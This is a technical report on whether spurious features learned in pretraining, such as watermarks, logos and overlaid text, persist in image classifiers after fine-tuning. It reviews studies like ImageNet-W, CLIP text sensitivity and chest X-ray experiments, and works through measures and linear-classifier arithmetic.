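# Persistence of spurious pretraining features through fine-tuning and transfer learning

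## What are spurious pretraining features, and when do they count as persisting?

Developers of image classifiers typically start with a network that someone else has trained on a large, general collection of pictures, and adapt it to their own task. The earlier training leaves the network responsive to many patterns, including some, such as watermarks, logos and overlaid text, that have no bearing on what the pictures show. Researchers call these patterns spurious features. Whether the network still responds to them after adaptation is a separate question from whether that response causes harm, and the evidence on the two questions differs considerably.

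Hospital systems print patient identifiers, hospital labels and other text onto chest X-rays, often in a corner. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined how a vision transformer trained on web photographs responds to this text. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and uses components called attention heads to weight them. Before the network had any training on X-rays, one of its 144 heads put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of an X-ray, the one with the printed letters "D CLINO". On 123 of 200 X-rays, this head gave the top-left corner more than twice the attention it gave the centre. After they retrained all twelve layers on X-rays, the head still favoured the corner on 125 of the 200.

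The rest of the experiment makes it less clear that this is persistence. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in a separately trained X-ray classifier, the diagnosis changed on 4.9% of the images where the head favours the corner and on 5.2% of the others. They conclude that many heads carry the text signal redundantly, so removing one, or even three, has no specific effect on the images where the head favours the corner. They may be right, but a classifier that ignores the corner would produce the same numbers. They measured how painting out the text changes attention but didn't measure its effect on the diagnosis.

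### Pretraining and adaptation

Pretraining is the initial training of a model on a large source dataset, such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose most common version has 1,000 classes. The developer then adapts the resulting source model to a target task using a target dataset, which is usually much smaller. The whole procedure is called transfer learning, and the further training on the target data is called fine-tuning.

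A network of this kind is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the final activations. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting such a network. In fixed-feature transfer, the developer freezes the source model, replaces its last layer with a new one that has an output for each target class, and trains only that layer. In full-network fine-tuning, the developer also replaces the last layer, but training can change every weight in the network.

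Fixed-feature transfer leaves a text detector below the last layer unchanged and determines only how much weight the new last layer gives it, whereas full-network fine-tuning can weaken the detector itself. Intermediate methods update some layers or add a few new weights. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies of foundation models (models pretrained on broad data to serve many target tasks) and found no consistent ranking among freezing the pretrained network, updating part of it and updating all of it.

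Transfer is attractive because labelled data are scarce. One of Salman and colleagues' target datasets has 20 training images for each of 102 kinds of flower, which is very little for a network that starts from random weights. In medicine the labels come from experts, whose time is expensive. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) says that most dental models start from weights learned elsewhere, usually on ImageNet, because dental datasets are modest in size. It adds that the benefit is not guaranteed, because earlier work on medical images found that ImageNet pretraining often gained little over small models trained directly on the target data.

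### Spurious features, inherited or newly learned

A spurious feature is a pattern that predicts the label in some dataset but has no bearing on what the label means. A standard example, also used in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), is a blue background in photographs of boats. A model that relies on the blue background takes a shortcut. This is also called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. These definitions are informal, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026) noted that the field still had no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

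According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between boats and water, and others come from the way people collected the data. For example, if a hospital images its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints its own label, the label will predict illness in that hospital's records but not elsewhere.

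A model adapted on those records could learn the label from the target data alone. An inherited feature is one the source model already responded to. The two can also combine, because a source model that already detects text can easily learn to use it as a shortcut during fine-tuning if printed text happens to correlate with disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi give this as the reason their corner-reading head survived, although they do not measure how strongly text and disease are correlated in their fine-tuning images. Careful cleaning of the target dataset removes the opportunity to learn a new shortcut, but it does not by itself remove an old response from the weights.

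In work on spurious features, "watermark" means visible text or a logo laid over an image, such as the Chinese characters that ImageNet-trained networks detect. Developers also use the word for a secret behaviour they train into a model so they can later prove the model is theirs. They want that behaviour to survive fine-tuning, and "ownership mark" is a better name for it.

### Present, used, harmful

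A feature is present in an adapted model if someone can still read it from the model's internal activations. It is used if adding it to the input, or removing it, changes the model's predictions. It is harmful if that use causes errors where the model is deployed.

A toy classifier shows that a model can contain a spurious feature without using it, and can use it without doing harm. Its last layer computes a pneumonia score of 2 × (lung opacity) + *w* × (printed text), and it reports pneumonia when the score exceeds 1. The text activation is 1 on stamped X-rays and 0 on all others. With *w* = 0, the activations separate stamped from unstamped images perfectly, but stamping an image doesn't change the score, so the feature is present but unused. With *w* = 0.3, the model uses the feature. An X-ray with an opacity of 0.4 then scores 0.8 unstamped and 1.1 stamped, so adding the stamp changes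 the diagnosis to pneumonia. This does harm only if the clinic stamps its images and some healthy patients have opacities between 0.35 and 0.5. In a clinic where stamps are correlated with illness, the same weight could raise accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a version of this for regression models, showing that reliance on a spurious correlation can lower the error on test data that share it.

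Real networks also show the gap between the presence of a feature and its use. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, froze a network trained to find disease on chest X-rays and fitted a new last layer to predict the patient's self-reported race. It scored 0.78 to 0.80 on a scale (the AUC, explained below) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't establish that the disease model had learned to rely on race, because a network trained only on ImageNet photographs scored 0.77 to 0.79 on the same test, and one with random weights still scored 0.67 to 0.75. Information about the input passes through a network whether or not its task needs it, so a positive result on this test is necessary but far from sufficient for a claim of use.

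In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on two versions of an X-ray dataset. Patients with and without the condition had similar ages in one version, while their mean ages differed by about eleven years in the other. They then compared models from which age could be predicted about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for models trained on the balanced version and by 47% for the others. Age is an imperfect example of a spurious feature because it can have a legitimate bearing on disease, but the comparison shows that a feature can be equally present in two models and affect their performance very differently.

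Brown and colleagues' skin-disease model shows that the inference also fails in the other direction. The model encoded age strongly, and its accuracy on acne varied strongly with age. But when they raised and lowered the amount of age information in the network, the accuracy gap did not change systematically (*p* = 0.07, so a weak effect is still possible). So even when a model encodes a feature and its accuracy varies with that feature, the encoding does not necessarily explain the variation.

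The two experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and neither concerns watermarks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites a similar result from an experiment on synthetic brain scans, in which networks encoded signals that their main task did not use. Evidence of harm is the hardest to get because it requires data from outside the place where the developers built the model. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of their 705 studies.

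### Four measures

**Attack success rate (ASR).** The name comes from security research, where an attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data. Salman and colleagues borrowed the measure to follow a planted feature, a yellow square that they had added to some of the source images. For a classifier *C*, an image *x* with true label *y*, and an operation *T* that adds the pattern,

ASR = P( *C*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *y*, given that *C*(*x*) = *y* ).

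If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 180 of those 900 are misclassified once the square is added, the ASR is 180/900, or 20%. The ASR is meant to measure how much the model uses the pattern. However, any overlay hides part of the picture and will cause some errors even in a model that was never trained on the pattern, so an ASR means little without a baseline.

**AUC of a single neuron.** To find neurons that detect watermarks, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, took 998 ImageNet images, made copies with random strings of seven characters laid over them, and compared each neuron's activation on the two sets. The AUC is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random watermarked image than to a random plain one, with ties counting half:

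*A* = P( *f*(watermarked) > *f*(plain) ) + ½ P( *f*(watermarked) = *f*(plain) ).

Suppose the activations are 0.9 and 0.4 on two watermarked images and 0.5 and 0.1 on two plain ones. The watermarked image has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairs, so *A* = 0.75. A neuron that switches off on watermarked images has an *A* near 0 but detects watermarks as well as one with an *A* near 1, so Bykov and colleagues also report *d* = max(*A*, 1 − *A*). For a neuron inside the network, this measures presence. For an output neuron, whose activation is the score of a class, it comes closer to measuring use, although a score can shift without changing which class scores highest.

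**Shift in predicted classes.** Here the experimenter lays the pattern over every test image and counts how often the model predicts each class before and after:

Δ*ₖ* = (share of images predicted as class *k* with the overlay) − (share predicted as class *k* without it).

On a test set with ten equally common classes, an accurate model predicts each about 10% of the time. If 45% of its predictions fall on one class after the overlay, Δ for that class is +35 percentage points. The ASR would measure the errors but not their concentration in one class, and strongly concentrated errors are better evidence of a learned association than scattered ones.

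**Error gap between groups.** Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measure bias as a difference in false positive rates, where a false positive is an image that the model wrongly assigns to the class:

gap = FPR(group 1) − FPR(group 2), with FPR = false positives / all true negatives in the group.

True negatives here are the images that really lack the attribute. If a model finds bags under the eyes of 30 out of 200 women who have none, and of 10 out of 200 such men, the gap is 15% − 5% = 10 points. The groups could also be images with and without a logo. Of the four measures, this one is the most closely tied to harm, if the test images resemble those in deployment, but it reveals the least about causes. Glocker and colleagues found gaps between racial groups in how often a model wrongly reported "no finding" on X-rays. Most of these gaps shrank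 or vanished when they resampled the test set so that the groups matched in age and disease frequency.

### Comparison models

None of these numbers alone shows that a model inherited its sensitivity from pretraining. If the model with an ASR of 20% began as an ImageNet network, its sensitivity may come from pretraining, from the target data, or from the damage the overlay does to any image. Separating these causes requires two more models.

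One comparison is with a network trained from scratch on the target data. If that network also reaches 20%, pretraining is not needed to explain the result. If it stays at 5%, pretraining made some difference, though not necessarily through the feature in question, because a pretrained network differs from an untrained one in nearly every way. With few target images, the pretrained network is usually much more accurate, as Wang and Russakovsky observed.

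The other comparison is with a network adapted in the same way from a source model without the feature. If this network shows an ASR of 6%, the remaining 14 points come from the feature. This comparison is stronger but harder to arrange, because it requires pretraining a second source model on data that lack the pattern. Salman and colleagues could do this for their yellow square. For patterns that ImageNet already contained, they compared against training from scratch. Wang and Russakovsky used an intermediate option. They compared a source model trained to tell men from women with others trained on attributes such as wearing a hat, which they describe as less biased rather than free of gender information.

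A feature persists in use if adding it changes the adapted model's predictions more than it changes those of either comparison model. Claims that a feature is present also need a baseline, as Glocker's random-weight network shows. Muhumuza and Kalenzi followed the same head before and after fine-tuning, which is good evidence that its attention to corners came from pretraining. But they did not train a transformer from scratch on X-rays, and such a network might also have developed a head that attends to corners.

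## Which spurious features do widely used pretrained models carry?

The best-documented example is Chinese watermarks, which networks learn to associate with cardboard boxes because many ImageNet training images in the class "carton" have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, report that the characters name carton factories or people to contact there, so the correlation probably existed on the web before ImageNet. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), an earlier analysis had found that VGG16, an older ImageNet network, uses the characters to predict "carton". Several other classes contain similar watermarks, and carton images often also have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner.

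The validation images, which researchers use to measure accuracy, include no watermarked cartons. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, correctly classifies 48% of the cartons in this set, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes. This gap would be expected if the network had learned to look for the watermark's characters, but cartons could also be hard to recognise for other reasons, such as their plain appearance.

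### ImageNet-W and the carton watermark

To measure the effect directly, Li and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-W by overlaying the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in semi-transparent white characters, across the middle of every ImageNet validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. An overlay hides part of the picture, so it should not help unless the network uses it as evidence for the class. The validation set has only 50 carton images, but a net gain of 20 correct classifications is far too large to be chance.

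Across the models in the main comparison, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average (Bykov and colleagues cite it as 10.6). This average depends heavily on the choice of models, since seven versions of ResNet-50 lost between 14.8 and 26.7 points, while the vision transformers lost between 3.1 and 8.7.

Much of this 26.7-point loss is unrelated to the carton association. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose a hundredfold, from 0.07% on plain images to about 7.6% on watermarked ones, but that increase is less than a third of the loss. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, lost 4.4 points, although its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. The 26.7-point loss therefore combines the effects of a learned association and ordinary damage to the image, and possibly of associations with other classes.

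Li and colleagues also repeated the ResNet-50 test with other texts, which helps to separate these causes:

| Overlaid text | Loss in overall accuracy (points) | Gain on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 | 40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 | 34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | 7.8 | 4 |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 | 8 |
| Chinese, the numerals one to six | 6.1 | 22 |
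| Latin letters, a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | 2.7 | 18 |

The Chinese numerals and the English word lower overall accuracy by about the same amount, but the numerals raise accuracy on cartons by 22 points and the English word raises it by 8. Damage to the picture can't explain that difference, so the script clearly matters. The shape of the characters matters too, since the numerals have few strokes and a much smaller effect than the word for "shortcut". The table suggests that ResNet-50 has a detector for dense East Asian writing, which responds more strongly the closer the overlay looks to the watermarks in the training set. This fits the results better than Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content, although they are right in the sense that the network responds to characters that never appeared on a carton.

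Larger pretraining datasets weaken the response to the watermark without removing it. RG-32gf, a convolutional network, lost 14.1 points when trained on ImageNet alone. The same design lost 6.5 points when pretrained on a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Because ImageNet was the target dataset, the second network may have learned the watermark during fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues' results for SWAG, a family of networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, suggest that full fine-tuning can increase reliance on watermarks. They tested four SWAG networks in two versions, one with only a new last layer trained on ImageNet and one with every weight fine-tuned. When a watermark was added to the test images, the fully fine-tuned version always gained more accuracy on cartons (30 points against 22, 24 against 18, 20 against 6, and 18 against 8), even though it lost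 less accuracy overall. These gains come from the same 50 carton images, so a difference of six points is three images. But the direction is the same in all four pairs, as would be expected if full fine-tuning strengthens a watermark detector that is weak in the frozen network.

CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet, by choosing the class name that best matches the picture. It still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that watermarked cartons also appear in LAION, a public collection of up to two billion captioned web images that developers use to train open versions of CLIP. The evidence is firmer for these open versions than for OpenAI's original. On carton images, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 5.6 to 13.8 points in the three LAION models and by 1.8 points in the original.

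Training a model to avoid a different shortcut can leave its reliance on the carton watermark unchanged or make it worse. Developers sometimes replace the backgrounds of training images so that a network stops relying on them, but the watermark lies over the object, so it remains. Repainting the images in random artistic styles is meant to reduce reliance on texture, but it preserves the outlines of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole problem, because suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when this happens. A model advertised as robust to backgrounds or textures may therefore still rely on watermarks.

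### Beyond cartons

Bykov and colleagues (2023) investigated which other ImageNet classes respond to watermarks. They tested 20 pretrained networks, from AlexNet to the transformers ViT and BEiT, on the 998 images described earlier, having removed two of the original 1,000 because they already had Chinese watermarks. They made four watermarked copies of the set, one each with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and one with Arabic digits. They drew the characters from the 20 most common in each script and placed each string at a random position. They then calculated the AUC of every class score in every network.

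Chinese text produced much higher values than the other three scripts. The classes that responded to it included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Bykov and colleagues also found that some other class scores reliably fell when Chinese characters appeared, which they did not find for the other scripts. Nearly all the networks had sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet had the most, 285 of 1,000.

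The number of classes that GoogLeNet would wrongly predict because of a watermark could be far smaller than 285, because a class can have a high AUC without ever being predicted. If the score for "broom" is 1.0 on every plain image and 1.5 on every watermarked one, the AUC is a perfect 1, but no prediction changes as long as the correct class scores 8.

By contrast, the classes most sensitive to Latin text included "web site" and "book jacket", which normally have text on them. Bykov and colleagues argue from this that sensitivity to Chinese characters is spurious, because brooms have nothing to do with Chinese writing, but that the same can't be said of sensitivity to other text.

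The argument is sound for the classes themselves but less reassuring about transfer. A photograph of a dog with a web address stamped across it still shows a dog, and on an X-ray a response to Latin letters is no more useful than a response to Chinese ones. Chinese characters also cover more of the image than Latin letters at the same font size, which may explain part of the difference between scripts. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because covering more of the image is unlikely to raise the scores of the same few classes across networks unless the dense strokes resemble something in those classes, as they might resemble the bristles of a broom.

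For transfer learning, the layer just below the class scores matters more than the scores themselves, because fixed-feature transfer reuses that layer unchanged. Bykov and colleagues found neurons in this layer of DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet that almost perfectly separate images with Chinese watermarks from images without them (*d* above 0.95).

Both of these studies began with a pattern the researchers already suspected. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for spurious features without starting from a suspected pattern. For each class, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to a network's internal activations, and visualised the resulting components to see what they respond to. They then tested each candidate feature on images that show it but not the object, and called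 the feature harmful if the network still predicted the class. In this report's terms, that result is strong evidence that the network uses the feature, while the harm depends on how often such images appear in deployment.

The images from these checks became Spurious ImageNet, a dataset anyone can use to test an ImageNet classifier. The supplement to the conference version of *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) lists "koala", "indigo bunting" and "mountain bike" as classes where the method found spurious features and an earlier search had found none. Since two careful searches of the same dataset disagreed about these classes, one search finding no spurious features in a class is weak evidence that the class has none.

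### How the training objective shapes the features

The explanation so far has been that networks respond to watermarks because ImageNet associates watermarks with cartons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) argue that the way a model learns matters more than the training data, at least for models that learn without class labels. They compared three such models: CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching two altered versions of the same image. All three used the ResNet-50 design, as did a fourth network trained with class labels for comparison.

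The first analysis used BiLRP, an explanation method that traces the similarity between a model's representations of two images back to the pairs of regions that produce it. When CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar, much of the similarity came from a printed logo in the lower-left corner, whereas for SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came from the truck. On photographs of fish, the similarity in all three models came mostly from the people pictured, and in CLIP particularly from their faces.

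To find out whether this affects predictions, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's features, once for eight kinds of truck and once for sixteen kinds of fish. They then tested the truck classifiers with a logo inserted into every image, and the fish classifiers on images that all contained people, rebalanced across the classes. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
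|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP was the most accurate model on ordinary trucks, but it fell behind the network trained with labels once every truck had a logo. All four classifiers learned from the same truck images, so the target data can't explain why only CLIP's accuracy fell so far. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, its accuracy on trucks with logos returned to 85.0%, which is good evidence that text caused the drop.

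The fish results need more caution because the fish test selects a different set of images, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to people, whereas the truck test only adds something to an image. The network trained with labels lost 2.0 points on the selected fish images. If that loss reflects harder images, subtracting it from the other networks' losses leaves about 5.5 points for Barlow Twins, but only 1.6 for SimCLR and 0.7 for CLIP. The evidence that people in the picture mislead the classifier is therefore good for Barlow Twins and fairly weak for SimCLR.

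**Why matching captions rewards text.** During training, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and calculates a similarity *s* for every image and caption. For each image, the loss in its simplest form is

loss = −log( exp(*s* with its own caption) / sum of exp(*s*) over all captions in the batch ).

The loss is small only if the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. In a batch of four captions, two might describe garbage trucks. A model that recognises trucks but can't read might give an image of one of these trucks a similarity of 5 with both truck captions and 0 with the other two. It then assigns the correct caption a probability of about 50%, for a loss of 0.70. If the correct caption names the company printed on the truck, a model that can also read the name might give that caption a similarity of 7, which raises the probability to 88% and lowers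 the loss to 0.13. Recognising faces also helps, because captions often name the people in a picture.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins train without captions. They take two random crops of an image, change the colours, and learn to represent the results as similar. This favours objects near the centre, which are likely to appear in both crops. If a crop spans 60% of the image's width and starts at a random position, it always includes the midpoint. It includes a point one tenth of the way in from the edge only a quarter of the time, so both crops include that point one time in sixteen. When an angler stands in the middle of a photograph, representing the angler is enough to match the crops, and training exerts little pressure to represent the fish as well. A logo in the corner of a truck photograph is even less useful for matching crops.

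The position of the pattern may also explain an apparent conflict with ImageNet-W. Li and colleagues found that text substantially hurt MoCo v3, another model that learns by matching crops. Its ResNet-50 version lost 20.7 points and a transformer version lost 16.0, compared with 6.7 for a transformer of the same size trained with labels. But carton watermarks run across the middle of the picture, where most crops include them. Neither group moved the text to test this explanation.

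Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects arise less from the data than from the learning method. Their comparison supports this better for the crop-matching models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, than for CLIP, which matches images to captions. Developers usually train SimCLR, Barlow Twins and supervised networks on ImageNet, so these models differ mainly in learning method. CLIP learned from web images that the other models were not trained on, and the LAION cartons show that such collections contain their own shortcuts. Separating the two explanations would require training a caption-matching model and a crop-matching model on the same images.

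Captions can also reduce reliance on a planted mark. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), researchers gave each of five chest X-ray labels its own symbol and stamped symbols onto 90% of the training images, using the correct ones nine times out of ten. A model that relied on the stamps would do very well on test images where the symbol matched the label and very badly where it did not. Learning from images and text together reduced that reliance. This result is compatible with CLIP's response to logos if the accompanying text never mentions the symbols, because representing them then doesn't help a model match images to text.

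### Newer models, 2025 and 2026

*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026), a benchmark of methods that edit a model's internal activations, finds the same contrast between models trained with text and models trained without it. The researchers froze three image models and trained small classifiers on top of them to recognise ten ImageNet classes. CLIP and Google's SigLIP had learned from images with text, while Meta's DINOv2 had learned from images alone. During training, the researchers overlaid pictures with the name of the correct class in transparent letters, and at test time they used the name of another class.

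Writing "husky" across pictures of cats cut CLIP's accuracy by 42 points and SigLIP's by 16. Writing "church" across pictures of goldfish cut CLIP's by 24 points and SigLIP's by 12. DINOv2 lost no accuracy in either case. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 never learned to attend to text because nothing in its training rewarded doing so.

The large drops overstate how often these models go wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the classifiers in a way that encouraged reliance on the words, and reported these pairs because the drops were large. With 50 test images per class, the worst case involves 21 cat images. The experiment does establish that CLIP and SigLIP features distinguish one written word from another, so a new last layer can use the words if they help predict the labels in the target data.

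The zero for DINOv2 has two possible explanations. Its features may contain too little information about the words, or they may represent cats and goldfish so well that the classifier did not need that information. Only the first would mean that DINOv2 is safe to adapt to a task where the objects are hard to recognise and text correlates with the label. The models also differ in training data, and the CLIP model is larger than the other two, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of training with text.

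Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are harder to test for spurious features because nobody can inspect all their training data for correlations. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing tests. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 194 mistakes that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as taking someone walking with ski poles to be skiing. The researchers then generated new pictures of each scene with and without the cue. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

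All fifteen models tested did worse than random guessing on the 124 original questions. Guessing would get 40.7% right, and the best models got 37.9%. The scores are low partly because the set contains only questions that GPT-4o had already failed. This selection lowered GPT-4o's own score (15.3%), and models trained on similar data are likely to share some of its mistakes.

The generated pictures are a fairer test, at least for models that were not used to choose the cases. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of questions correctly when the cue was present, compared with 85.5% on a random sample of ordinary questions from the same sources. Even this gap is probably larger than the effect of the cue alone, because the ordinary questions also differ in other ways. The fifteen models were also current in early 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

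In 37% of the cases, the most prominent object in the scene misled the model, and in another 33% it was misled by an object that usually accompanies something else. Yang and colleagues deliberately looked for cues like these, which, unlike watermarks, are often informative but sometimes misleading. An umbrella does make rain more likely, so a model that ignored umbrellas would be worse at judging the weather. They couldn't tell where the reliance on these cues came from, because they had no versions of the models from before or after each stage of training. But instructions reduced it. When they told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, so in many of these cases GPT-4o could find the right answer in the picture but gave the cue too much weight.

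## Why can fine-tuning leave a feature in place?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights to reduce its errors on the target images. If none of those images has a watermark, a response to watermarks causes no errors during training, so nothing corrects it. This argument is exact for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for deep networks, because the learning rate and the choice of layers to train also matter.

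### A linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score, the logit, as a weighted sum *w*·*x* of the input's features. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the logit into a probability. For an image *x* with label *y* (0 or 1), Salman and colleagues give the gradient of the loss as

∇ℓ = (σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*) *x*.

The bracket is a single number, the error in the predicted probability, so the gradient is a multiple of the image. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights. After any number of steps, the total change in *w* is a weighted sum of target images, so *w* keeps its source value in any direction at right angles to all of them.

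Suppose the source weights are (1.0, 0.5, 2.0). The first two features describe the object, and the third is 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 otherwise. No target image has a watermark. One target image is (0.4, 1.2, 0) with label 0. Its logit is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 and an error of 0.73. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step subtracts (0.029, 0.088, 0), and the new weights are (0.971, 0.412, 2.0). The third weight is unchanged, and no later step can change it, because the third feature is 0 in every target image.

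After training, the classifier might give a plain image a logit of −1, which is a probability of 0.27. Adding the watermark raises the logit by 2, to +1, and the probability to 0.73, so the prediction flips. Accuracy on the target test set does not reflect this if the test images also have no watermarks.

Salman and colleagues assume that there are fewer target images than input dimensions, which is usual in transfer learning. Their flower dataset has 2,040 training images, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A linear classifier on those pixels would keep its source weights in at least 148,488 directions. A given watermark may not lie entirely within those directions, because its pixels overlap with ordinary image content. The greater the overlap, the more fine-tuning can change the classifier's response to the watermark.

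For fine-tuning to leave the watermark feature's weight unchanged, the feature also has to be zero in the target images, not merely constant. If a hospital stamps every X-ray, the feature is always 1, and its weight receives the same updates as the classifier's bias, the constant added to every score. If the bias starts at 0, the stamp's weight starts at 2, and the target labels require the two to sum to 0, training lowers each by 1. The classifier works well at that hospital, but its logit is 1 too low on an unstamped X-ray from elsewhere.

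### Random watermarks, weight decay and mixed features

Now suppose the watermark appears on a random half of the target images, regardless of their labels. Consider images whose logit is −1 without the watermark, and assume 27% of them belong to the class. The classifier's predicted probability is then correct on average for the images without the watermark. But it gives the watermarked ones a probability of 0.73, so its average error is 0.46 on those and 0.23 across both halves. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step lowers the watermark's weight from 2.0 to about 1.998. If the other weights stay fixed, the watermark's weight falls below 0.1 in just under 3,000 steps and continues towards zero, the only value that makes the average error zero on both halves.

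Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also reduces the response and doesn't require any watermarked images. But it is usually far too slow. Each step multiplies a weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay). With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, 10,000 steps leave

(1 − 0.000005)^10,000 ≈ 0.951

of the original weight. The watermark's weight falls from 2.0 to 1.90, and adding the watermark still raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.71. Halving the weight would take about 139,000 steps.

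Real fine-tuning runs can be much shorter. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a network to tell cats from dogs with a learning rate of 0.005, a weight decay of 0.00005, and 25 passes through 970 images in batches of 256. In those roughly 100 steps, weight decay would remove about 0.0025% of a weight, or perhaps ten times that with momentum. Decay matters more at high learning rates. At the learning rate of 0.5 they used to pretrain on ImageNet, a decay of 0.0005 would leave only 8% of a weight after 10,000 steps.

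Fixed-feature transfer needs a different explanation, because the developer replaces the old last layer, including the weight of 2.0, with a new one that starts from small random values. If a frozen detector responded only to watermarks and stayed at zero on every target image, its new weight would keep its starting value, so a watermark would have little effect. A watermark is more likely to matter when the frozen detector also responds to something useful for the target task.

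Suppose the only useful activation is *h* = (object) + (watermark). The last layer can multiply *h* by a number but can't separate its two parts. Trained on plain images to predict the object, it gives *h* a weight of 1, so adding a watermark raises the score by 1. Putting watermarks on a random half of the target images helps only a little. If the object part has a variance of 1, the watermark part has a variance of 0.25, and the best weight by least squares is

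1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

A watermark still raises the score by 0.8, and the classifier now gives the object too little weight.

If a second activation responded only to the watermark, the last layer could give it a weight of −1 and cancel the watermark exactly. So a frozen network with a dedicated watermark detector can be easier to correct than one whose detectors all mix watermarks with objects. Mixing would also explain a result from Salman and colleagues, who put their yellow square on target images at random. The network stopped responding to the square under full fine-tuning, but not when its features were frozen.

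### What changes in deep networks

Unlike the linear example, a deep network uses the same weights to detect different visual patterns. An early-layer filter that responds to the strokes of a character in a watermark may also respond to whiskers or ribs. Training on cats can therefore change the network's response to watermarks, even if no cat image has one.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) analyses a model with two linear layers, which is between a linear classifier and a real network in complexity. A matrix *B* turns the input *x* into features *Bx*, and a last layer *v* turns the features into a score, *v*·(*Bx*). Each row of the gradient for *B* is again a weighted sum of target images, so fine-tuning does not change the features *Bu* for any direction *u* at right angles to all of those images.

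But *v* changes too, so the effect of *u* on the score can change even though its features don't. Suppose a watermark produces the features (2, 1), and fine-tuning on images without watermarks moves *v* from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.4). The watermark still produces the same features, but its effect on the score falls by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4. A different change in *v* could have increased the effect instead.

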